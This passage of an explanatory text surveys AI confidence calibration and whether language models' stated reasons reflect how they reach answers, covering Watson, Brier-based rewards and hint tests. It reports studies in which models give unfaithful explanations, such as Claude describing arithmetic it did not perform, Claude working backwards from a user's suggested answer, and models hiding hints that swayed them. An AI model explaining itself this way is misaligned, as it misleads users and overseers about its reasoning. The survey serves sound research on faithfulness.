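Watson's last step combines the scores from many scorers to choose an answer, as Gondek, Lally and colleagues explain in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*. They trained the model that combines the scores on about 25,000 *Jeopardy!* questions, which gave 5.7 million pairs of a question and a candidate answer. Each pair had 550 scores and a label, "right" or "wrong". Logistic regression found the weight for each score that best separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

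For a new clue, the model multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results to a fixed starting value. If the total is s, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−s). Here is a much simplified version for the Chile clue, with invented numbers:

| | Argentina | Bolivia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Popularity in searches | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Location | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Supporting passages | +1.2 | 0 |
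| Reliability of sources | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 | −1.9 |
| Confidence | .86 | .13 |

The total is the logarithm of the odds, so each line works much like a weight of evidence. MYCIN counted related items in full, but IBM's procedure fits all the weights together, so two scorers that nearly always agree split the weight between them.

Watson rated each candidate answer separately, so the confidences didn't have to add up to 1. All of them could be low if the search had missed the right answer. The search put the right answer among its first 250 candidates for only about 85% of clues.

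Two of the team's refinements resemble Heuer's advice to analysts. Being a country is strong evidence for a candidate answer if no other candidate is one, but poor evidence if nearly all of them are. The team therefore gave the model a second version of each score, measuring how far the candidate stands out from its rivals. Gondek and colleagues found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from adding these scores to a basic version of the model.

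The other refinement was more successful. For a given clue, many scorers do not apply. A scorer that compares dates, for example, is no use if the clue contains no date. The team added a flag for each missing score, so the model could treat "no evidence" differently from a score of zero. This is close to Heuer's distinction between unproven and disproved hypotheses, which MYCIN's answers could blur. The team's whole method of handling missing scores raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

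### The evidence profile

Because nobody can read 550 scores for each of 100 candidates, Ferrucci and colleagues grouped related scores into an evidence profile, which compares rival answers by type of evidence, such as location, dates or source reliability. In the real profile for the Chile clue, Bolivia scored higher than Argentina on popularity because newspapers had often reported its border dispute with Chile. Argentina scored higher on location, supporting passages and source reliability, and Watson correctly chose it.

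The profile shows a reason for rejecting Bolivia as well as the evidence in Bolivia's favour. But a reader can't tell from a high bar for "supporting passages" which passages they were or whether they were true.

The profile can reasonably be called faithful, because it summarises scores that the model used, but it can mislead readers about how much each score mattered. In *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013) removed scorers and ran the system again. Watson answered 71.1% of 3,508 new clues correctly with all 50 evidence scorers and 50.0% with none. Removing any single scorer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing all 16 that checked the type of answer lowered it by just under five.

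A fault in one scorer usually doesn't change Watson's answer. But this is only true on average, and a particular answer may depend heavily on one scorer. For example, Brown and colleagues found that a scorer for geographical relations added 1.9 points on the questions it applied to, but would have added much less on a random sample.

### Answering only when confident

The team judged Watson's confidence figures by letting it skip the questions where its confidence was lowest. If the figures are useful, precision, the share of attempted questions that Watson gets right, should rise as it attempts fewer questions.

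| | Questions attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier system, after four weeks of adaptation | 100% | 13% |
| The same system | 5% | 47% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winning contestants | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during his 74-game winning streak | 62% | 92% |

The human figures aren't directly comparable, because contestants could answer only when they buzzed in first. If Watson attempted 700 out of 1,000 questions at 85% precision, it would get about 595 right and 105 wrong.

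The finished system was right on 71.1% of all clues. If it was right on 85% of the 70% it was surest of, it would have been right on only about 39% of the clues it skipped. Since a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, attempting those clues would have lost money on average.

Precision at 70% depends only on the order in which Watson ranks its answers, so halving every confidence figure would not change it. The decision to answer during a game also depends on the figure itself. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, explain that Watson normally answered when its confidence was above 50%, and that it was slightly overconfident near that point. One cause may be that the team gave wrong answers only half weight in training, because the system performed best that way. Without later correction, this doubles the estimated odds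 that an answer is correct, so a candidate with a true chance of one in three would get a confidence of 50%.

Near the end of a game, Watson changed its confidence threshold for answering. A player with slightly less than half the leader's score may have to attempt the last clue whatever the risk, while one with slightly more than half may do best to stay silent, even if the answer is equally likely to be right in both cases. A user who saw only that Watson had answered would not know whether it had high confidence or had lowered its threshold because of the score.

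### Three ways to get a figure from a language model

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. The model writes "80%" the same way it writes the rest of its answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The figure may be accurate, but it need not come from any calculation of probability.

A researcher can also read the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose the question about the silent factory is multiple choice, and the model gives .42 to "A" (breakdown), .07 to "B" (strike) and .21 to "C" (cash shortage), with the remaining .30 spread over other tokens. Dividing the three answers' probabilities by their total of .70 gives .60, .10 and .30. These figures measure how strongly the model prefers one listed answer to the others, and they add up to 1 even if the real cause, such as a fire, is not listed.

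This is harder with free text, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and the probability is split among them. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability the model assigns to "true". This requires access to token probabilities, which users who see only the finished text don't have.

The third way is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words. If it answers "breakdown" in seven runs out of ten, the agreement is 70%. This measures how stable the answer is, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it in all ten runs.

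Repeated runs can also expose inconsistent figures. If a model gives 90% confidence to a breakdown in one run and 90% to a cash shortage in the next, at least one of the figures must be far too high. A researcher can combine repeated runs with stated confidence by weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence.

Early results for language models were mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that token probabilities could be reasonably well calibrated for multiple-choice questions, according to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, Tian and colleagues got models to state well-calibrated confidence figures for short answers by wording the request carefully. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that stated figures were less accurate than figures read from inside the model. All of these studies used models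 that are now several generations old.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

If an agent assigns 90% confidence to each of ten conclusions and six prove right, the gap between its confidence and its success rate is 30 percentage points. When an agent gives many different confidence levels, researchers usually sort them into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and measure the gap in each. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with more weight for bins that contain more conclusions. The example has only one bin, so the error is 0.30.

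The Brier score measures the error of each conclusion separately. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it, and averages the squares. Lower is better. This is how the agent's score compares with the one it would have received for stating 60%:

| Stated probability | Six right conclusions | Four wrong conclusions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
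| 90% | 6 × .1² = .06 | 4 × .9² = 3.24 | 3.30 / 10 = .33 |
| 60% | 6 × .4² = .96 | 4 × .6² = 1.44 | 2.40 / 10 = .24 |

An agent that states 60% confidence in each of ten conclusions, six of them right, has no calibration error. Its Brier score is still .24, because the confidence is the same for the right conclusions and the wrong ones. A reader with time to check only some of them can't use it to decide which to check first.

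Another agent might give 90% confidence to half of its 100 conclusions and 30% to the other half. If it is right on 45 of the first 50 and 15 of the second 50, it is also right 60% of the time and perfectly calibrated. But its Brier score is .15, and a reader knows which half to check.

Researchers measure this ability to separate right from wrong with the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The agent that always states 60% has an AUC of .50, no better than guessing, and the second agent has an AUC of .81. An agent can also have a high AUC but poor calibration, for instance if it gives 99% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones.

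### Rewarding calibration

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes rewarded responses more likely. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, regardless of the confidence the model states.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier term from this reward. Their model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. It then receives

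reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | .20 |
| 90% | .99 | −.81 | .27 |
| 60% | .84 | −.36 | .36 |
| 30% | .51 | −.09 | .27 |

The model does best by stating 60%. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating p, and its average reward is then p², so an answer more likely to be right earns more on average. Without this property, a model might learn to give answers it could be certain were wrong and state a confidence of 0%. Under this reward, that strategy would earn nothing, which is less than an honest guess would earn on average.

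Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, lacks this protection and can reward wrong answers. With natural logarithms, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right gains .50 on average for correctness but loses .69 for uncertainty, even if the model correctly states its confidence as 50%. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence loses nothing, so it scores higher.

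The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They kept both, one or neither of those paragraphs, so some questions had much better evidence than others. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error, same task | AUC, same task | Calibration error, other tasks | AUC, other tasks |
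|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | .53 | .54 | .40 | .54 |
| Stated, after ordinary training | .37 | .50 | .46 | .50 |
| Token probabilities, after ordinary training | .36 | .72 | .42 | .60 |
| Separate classifier, after ordinary training | .07 | .66 | .24 | .58 |
| Stated, after training with the Brier term | .03 | .69 | .21 | .68 |

Ordinary training seems to have made the model's stated confidence uninformative. The model was right on 63.0% of questions of the familiar kind, and its calibration error and Brier score were both .37. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same two scores. Training with the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error, and accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1%.

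The new model still wasn't very good at spotting its own mistakes. Its Brier score was .21, compared with about .24 for a model with the same accuracy that always said "62%". Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did (.72 against .69), but they were far too high. The team thinks this is because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the words are almost certain by the time it writes them.

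The separate classifier is closest to Watson's method, since it is a second model trained to predict whether an answer is right. On the familiar task it was nearly as well calibrated as the model trained with the Brier term. Both methods had learned from known results, which evidently mattered more on that task than whether the confidence figure came from the model itself or from a second program. The classifier required more computation, because the team had to train and run two large models.

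On unfamiliar tasks, the Brier-trained model's calibration error rose from .03 to .21, so a stated confidence of 80% might mean a success rate of about 60%. This is still much better than the .46 after ordinary training, but a user who had seen only the first result would trust the model's stated confidence too much. The proof that the reward encourages accurate confidence applies to the questions used in training and doesn't guarantee accuracy on other kinds of questions. Watson's designers avoided most of this problem by training and testing on the same quiz.

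In a second experiment, on mathematics, the Brier term reduced calibration error from .26 to .10. The team also showed one version of the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before the reinforcement learning. This version had the best calibration but was noticeably less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, possibly because it had lost some of what it had learned earlier.

These results come from one small model, and larger models may behave differently. Other researchers have since built on the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, uses confidence statements about the reasoning as well as the final answer.

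### Confidence after a web search

Many current agents look things up before answering. Good evidence should make an agent both more accurate and more confident, but the two may not rise together. In *Look It Up* (2025, later updated with tests from August 2026), Kale tested this by giving GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 783 factual questions twice, once without web search and once with up to two searches. The models stated a confidence between 0 and 1 each time.

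According to Kale, search made all four models more accurate but overconfident. Calibration error was .08 to .14 without search and .17 to .27 with it. For GPT-5, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7% and calibration error from .10 to .17.

These figures can't all be correct. If GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time, it could have been overconfident by at most 9.3 percentage points, even if it had stated 100% for every answer, so overconfidence can't explain an error of .17. The Brier score in that case would be .093, but Kale reports .29. The answer counts don't fit either. GPT-5 searched on 655 questions and got 524 of them right, so even if it had answered the other 128 correctly, its accuracy would have been only 83%.

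The experiment is well designed and worth repeating, but its published numbers are not good evidence about how search affects calibration. A calibration problem is still plausible, because a model that has read an outdated page may have no sign that anything is wrong. Most of the failures Kale's annotators examined came from poor search terms or from outdated or weak sources, and few came from misreading a good source.

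Agents on long research tasks search many times and combine what they find. *DualStake* (2026) notes that the calibration of these agents has received relatively little attention, and that earlier work measured confidence only after the final answer. Its method also records confidence at each step. In the factory case, a reader could then see whether an agent's 65% confidence had risen steadily as evidence came in or had jumped after one doubtful web page. Recording these estimates doesn't make them accurate, so they would also need to be tested against results.

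### How readers judge a model's confidence

A well-calibrated confidence figure helps readers only if they see it. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge a model's reliability from its explanations alone. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, along with a model's answers and explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the models' token probabilities.

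In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' normal explanations. Their estimates barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although the token probabilities did so fairly well:

| Model | AUC of token probabilities | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .75 | .59 |
| PaLM 2 | .75 | .60 |
| GPT-4o | .78 | .59 |

So the models' probabilities contained useful information that their explanations didn't pass on. Readers also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of their questions right, so a reader with a fair idea of how often these models were right in ordinary use could have guessed too high. This wouldn't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on readers knowing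 the average success rate.

The other 179 participants saw explanations that the researchers had varied in stated confidence and length. Each began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was either long, short, or only the phrase and the answer. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34.

Readers sensibly gave lower estimates when the model's phrase expressed doubt. But they also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, even though the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was .54 with long explanations and .57 with only the phrase, a difference the researchers did not consider meaningful. A long self-report can therefore make a conclusion more persuasive without making it easier to check.

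Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrase matched the model's token probabilities. They kept only the responses in which the confidence expressed by the phrase happened to match the probability. Among these, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging because the improvement would require only a change of wording. However, the analysis reused existing responses, and nobody in the experiment used a model that chose its phrases this way.

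In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's. Matching the phrase to the probability helped them judge the model but did not make their answers more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they changed its answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The information might be more useful to a specialist, such as an intelligence analyst or a doctor, who could look for a better answer after learning that the model's was doubtful.

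The phrases also affected the reasons that followed them. In one physics question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it justified the doubt by writing that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

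## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

Unlike MYCIN, a language model keeps no record of how it reached an answer, so it can make up a reason, as GPT-3.5 did about the carts. If a user asks why it named a breakdown as the cause, the model reads the conversation, including its own answer, and generates more text. That text may describe the computation behind the answer, or it may only be a plausible justification for it.

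Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is closer to a trace, because the model reads the chain as it writes the answer, so the chain can affect the answer. But parts of the question that the chain doesn't mention can affect the answer too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Recent models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

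### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's explanation with the computation that produced its answer. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features activated which. They then suppressed or swapped features in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

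When Claude added 36 and 59, two processes ran side by side. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other found that the last digit was 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer, and it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

Claude's explanation uses correct arithmetic and reaches the right answer, so checking it would not reveal that Claude did the sum differently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

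In a more worrying example from the same team, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. The team found that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When they changed the user's figure, Claude's working changed to match. A user would naturally take this working as an independent check, although it came from the user's own answer.

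These examples show that a mismatch can happen but not how often it does. The method gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

### The hint test

Tracing even a short prompt took a person several hours. Researchers therefore more often use a test that needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
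2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the model's explanation acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found cues such as an expert's opinion steered models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of hint on two models that write long chains of thought. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended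 to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The sixth hint, which moved a wrong answer to the top of the list, changed so few answers that Young left it out of the comparison. The other five changed 10,276 answers. Young then used two automatic methods to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. One used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The other searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

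| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
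| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude's judgments, the rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young's conclusion that models are least open about social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, depends on the scoring method. The professor's hint has the second-lowest rate when Claude judges the answers and the highest under the keyword search. Much of the gap is probably because the keyword search counted any mention of what the professor believed, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. Young did not check either method against human readers.

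The result for DeepSeek-R1 also differs from the earlier one, at 74.8% instead of 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges may have been more lenient. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models within one experiment, but are poor estimates of how often a model's explanations are faithful in ordinary use.

A model can also switch to the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason more faithfully, reduced this risk in its version of the test by using only questions that the model had answered correctly without the hint, and by asking for free answers instead of offering a list. The usual rate still covers only the cases in which the hint worked, so a model that attributed its answer to the hint every time, even when the hint had no effect, would score 100%.

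Young also searched the chains and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the models were asked only to select an answer, not to list what influenced them. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

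### What a missing hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, because any explanation of reasonable length leaves things out. They ran the test on three small models, and it marked at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced each failed chain with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the chain had contributed to the original answer and passed this second test. In many settings more than 20% of the failed chains passed, and in one setting 60% did.

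The objection is fair, but a chain can contribute to an answer and still omit what prompted it. Suppose the file on the silent factory includes a note saying the company's director suspects a breakdown. The agent reads the note, writes three sentences about the repair vans and the full car park, and concludes that a machine has broken down. Deleting those sentences might well change the conclusion. But an analyst who doesn't know the note influenced the agent will think it independently confirmed the director's view. Zaman and Srivastava themselves found that part of a hint's influence can pass through a chain that never mentions it.

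Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. One model had an almost 90% chance of acknowledging the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely raised the chance for hints hidden in data tags or formatting. The researchers take the high figure as a sign that the model's single explanations were incomplete. The figure shows that the model can mention the hint, but a model that did so only 13% of the time would reach 89% in 16 independent attempts (1 − .87¹⁶), and users normally read only one explanation.

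The hint test may also become less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test works only on models that hints can mislead, and that hints mislead stronger models less often.

### Removing a stated reason

The alternative is to remove or change something already in the question, as in the repair-van test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that does this automatically. It finds odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then tries 5 to 15 edits to each prompt to find the cause. Because a model's responses vary from run to run, CHIVE collects 30 for each version of the prompt.

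In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short piece of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the model made the error in only one of 30. It evidently relied on the input names rather than the arithmetic.

Most of these experiments examine why a model chose an answer, but the same method can test why it rejected another. Suppose an agent reports that a cash shortage is unlikely because steel still arrives at the factory. An experimenter deletes the steel deliveries from the file and runs the agent again, perhaps 30 times. If the agent now takes a cash shortage seriously, the deliveries probably mattered. If it still rejects the idea, the deliveries may have had no effect, or the repair vans, which also count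 against a cash shortage, may be enough evidence without them.

For example, suppose the agent starts by giving a cash shortage a 50% chance, each of the two facts divides the odds by four, and the agent rejects anything below 25%:

| Facts in the file | Odds of a cash shortage | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and vans | 1 to 16 | 6% | Rejected |
| Steel only | 1 to 4 | 20% | Rejected |
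| Vans only | 1 to 4 | 20% | Rejected |
| Neither | 1 to 1 | 50% | Not rejected |

Both facts influence the agent, but it still rejects the hypothesis if only one is removed. An experimenter who records only the verdict would wrongly conclude that neither reason was real. Recording the probability too gives a better indication, since it rises from 6% to 20%. Removing reasons together also helps. There are seven combinations to try with three stated reasons and 31 with five.

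Removing a fact may not change even the probability. An agent might reject a hypothesis as soon as it finds one disqualifying fact, as a single false clause stops a MYCIN rule. If the file contains two such facts, removing one would change nothing. Language models often reach an answer by several routes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reached Austin partly by identifying Texas first and partly through a direct link from Dallas. They found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

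A change in the verdict isn't conclusive either, because an edit can alter more than the experimenter intended. Deleting the steel deliveries leaves the agent with no information about steel, but replacing them with "no steel has arrived" adds evidence of a cash shortage, which could change the verdict even if the original deliveries had played no part in it. Karvonen and colleagues' main evaluation excluded edits that changed several things at once.

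Looking inside a model can sometimes reveal an alternative that its explanation leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the upper right side of the abdomen. Claude suggested asking about disturbed vision, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Its quoted rationale mentioned only preeclampsia and a severe form of it. But features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which it didn't mention, were also active. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits those disorders. The experiment doesn't show why Claude favored preeclampsia.

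An experimenter can also let the model choose the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model rewrites its input so that its own answer should change, and the researchers then run the model on the new version to see whether it does. This test would be a good way to check the indicators that Directive 203 asks for. If an agent reports that an end to the steel deliveries would make a cash shortage more likely, an experimenter can add that event to the file and see whether the agent then rates a shortage as more likely.

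### Predicting a model's other answers

If an explanation describes how a model makes decisions, it should help a reader predict the model's decisions in similar cases. Mayne and colleagues tested this on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model sees that decision and a description of another patient who differs in at most two respects. It predicts the first model's decision about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

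The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. Their explanations raised the predictor's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped human readers too, although the benefit depended on how the researchers chose the new questions.

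A sensible explanation might help the predictor even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its decision. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
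| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was more useful for prediction in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitute explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of an explanation's predictive value came from making a reasonable case for the answer. The remaining advantage could also arise without the model observing its own computation. A model that puts unusual weight on age in heart disease may mention age whenever it writes about the disease, and the same weighting will affect its decisions about other patients.

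Some explanations made prediction worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it wouldn't.

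The average score was lowest for moral dilemmas like this one, at 6.0%, and highest for diagnosing diabetes, at 42.8%. Part of the shortfall comes from models answering inconsistently, which no explanation could fix. Mayne and colleagues estimated that perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's usual answers would give a score of 77.8%, while its explanations gave 35.6%.

### Models that report how they weigh evidence

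Researchers can check an explanation more directly if they know what is driving the model's decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained known preferences into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each choice involved five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

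From the models' later choices, the team calculated the weights each model was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report the weights. They also put the questions to the original models, which had not learned the preferences, to find out how well common sense alone would do. In a second stage, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

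| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the weights | .10 | −.01 |
| After learning the preferences | .54 | .50 |
| After training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |

The control makes this strong evidence that the models could report something real about their decisions, but their accuracy was moderate. A correlation of .54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights (.54²), and .74 means about 55%.

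Training on reports also helped with new characters whose preferences the team had not set. The correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for the smaller model. This result is harder to interpret because a model could rely on common sense. Most people like a larger flat, so a model that shares this preference could guess the weight it gives to size without introspection.

Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to describe them, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. The models also reported their general preferences, not the cause of a particular decision. Similarly, an agent in the factory case might accurately report how much weight it usually gives to suppliers' deliveries. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't establish that the agent rejected a cash shortage this time because of the steel.

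### Whether models have special access to themselves

A model might describe itself accurately by drawing on general knowledge about models like it. Researchers use the term "privileged access" for the stronger claim that a model can obtain information about its own workings that an outside observer can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports the claim. After training, models explained their own internal features, and the effects of changing their internal activity or input, better than other models could, even more capable ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models have this advantage but argues that it follows from how they are built and need not involve anything like introspection, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model first has to learn to translate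 them.

Other results count against privileged access. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an experiment on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models guessed their own temperature no better than that of other models. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour. Each learned from identical data about itself and about the other, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

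For someone checking an agent's report, the accuracy of the explanation matters more than how the model arrived at it. But if models have no special access to their own reasoning, a second model that has seen the same evidence could explain the agent's conclusions just as well.

### Training models to give better explanations

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns the hint test into a training method. A model answers a question with a hint and writes its chain of thought. A second model reads the chain and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain to state the hint's role. Training then makes the model more likely to write chains that lead to correct predictions and less likely to write misleading ones. The model may still follow hints, because the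 method rewards it only for revealing their influence.

The score also penalises a model for saying that the hint influenced its answer when it didn't. It multiplies the share of influenced answers that the second model correctly identifies by the share of uninfluenced answers that the second model correctly identifies, then takes the square root. A model that cited the hint's influence every time would score zero, because the second model would identify none of the uninfluenced answers correctly.

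Training raised this score by about 35 points, but on more varied questions without planted hints, it raised the accuracy of the predictions by only 2 percentage points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an option instead of for one. So a model that has learned to report what led it to choose a breakdown may still omit what led it to reject a cash shortage.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of CHIVE's experiments, which cover far more kinds of behaviour. After responding, the model had to answer questions such as whether renaming the inputs would have changed its description of the code. Training made it much better at this, including on prompts from a different source and on hint tests it had not trained on. However, it did no better overall than Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that only read the same conversation.

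Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. In the hint test, the largest model's accuracy at attributing its answers to the hint rose from 59% to 68%, but a smaller model did not improve. On other behaviour, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often made confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, many of which were wrong.

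Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled concepts. None helped another model predict the effects of the edits. The tools usually detected both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. One tool's output included such a link in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed.

Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and look at the result, without relying on an explanation. A full investigation by CHIVE costs one or two dollars. Editing works for the steel deliveries because an experimenter can delete them from the file. It is much harder when the suspected cause is not in the file, such as an unstated inference by the model that the task may be a test.

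## Fault-finding agents and their reports of likely causes

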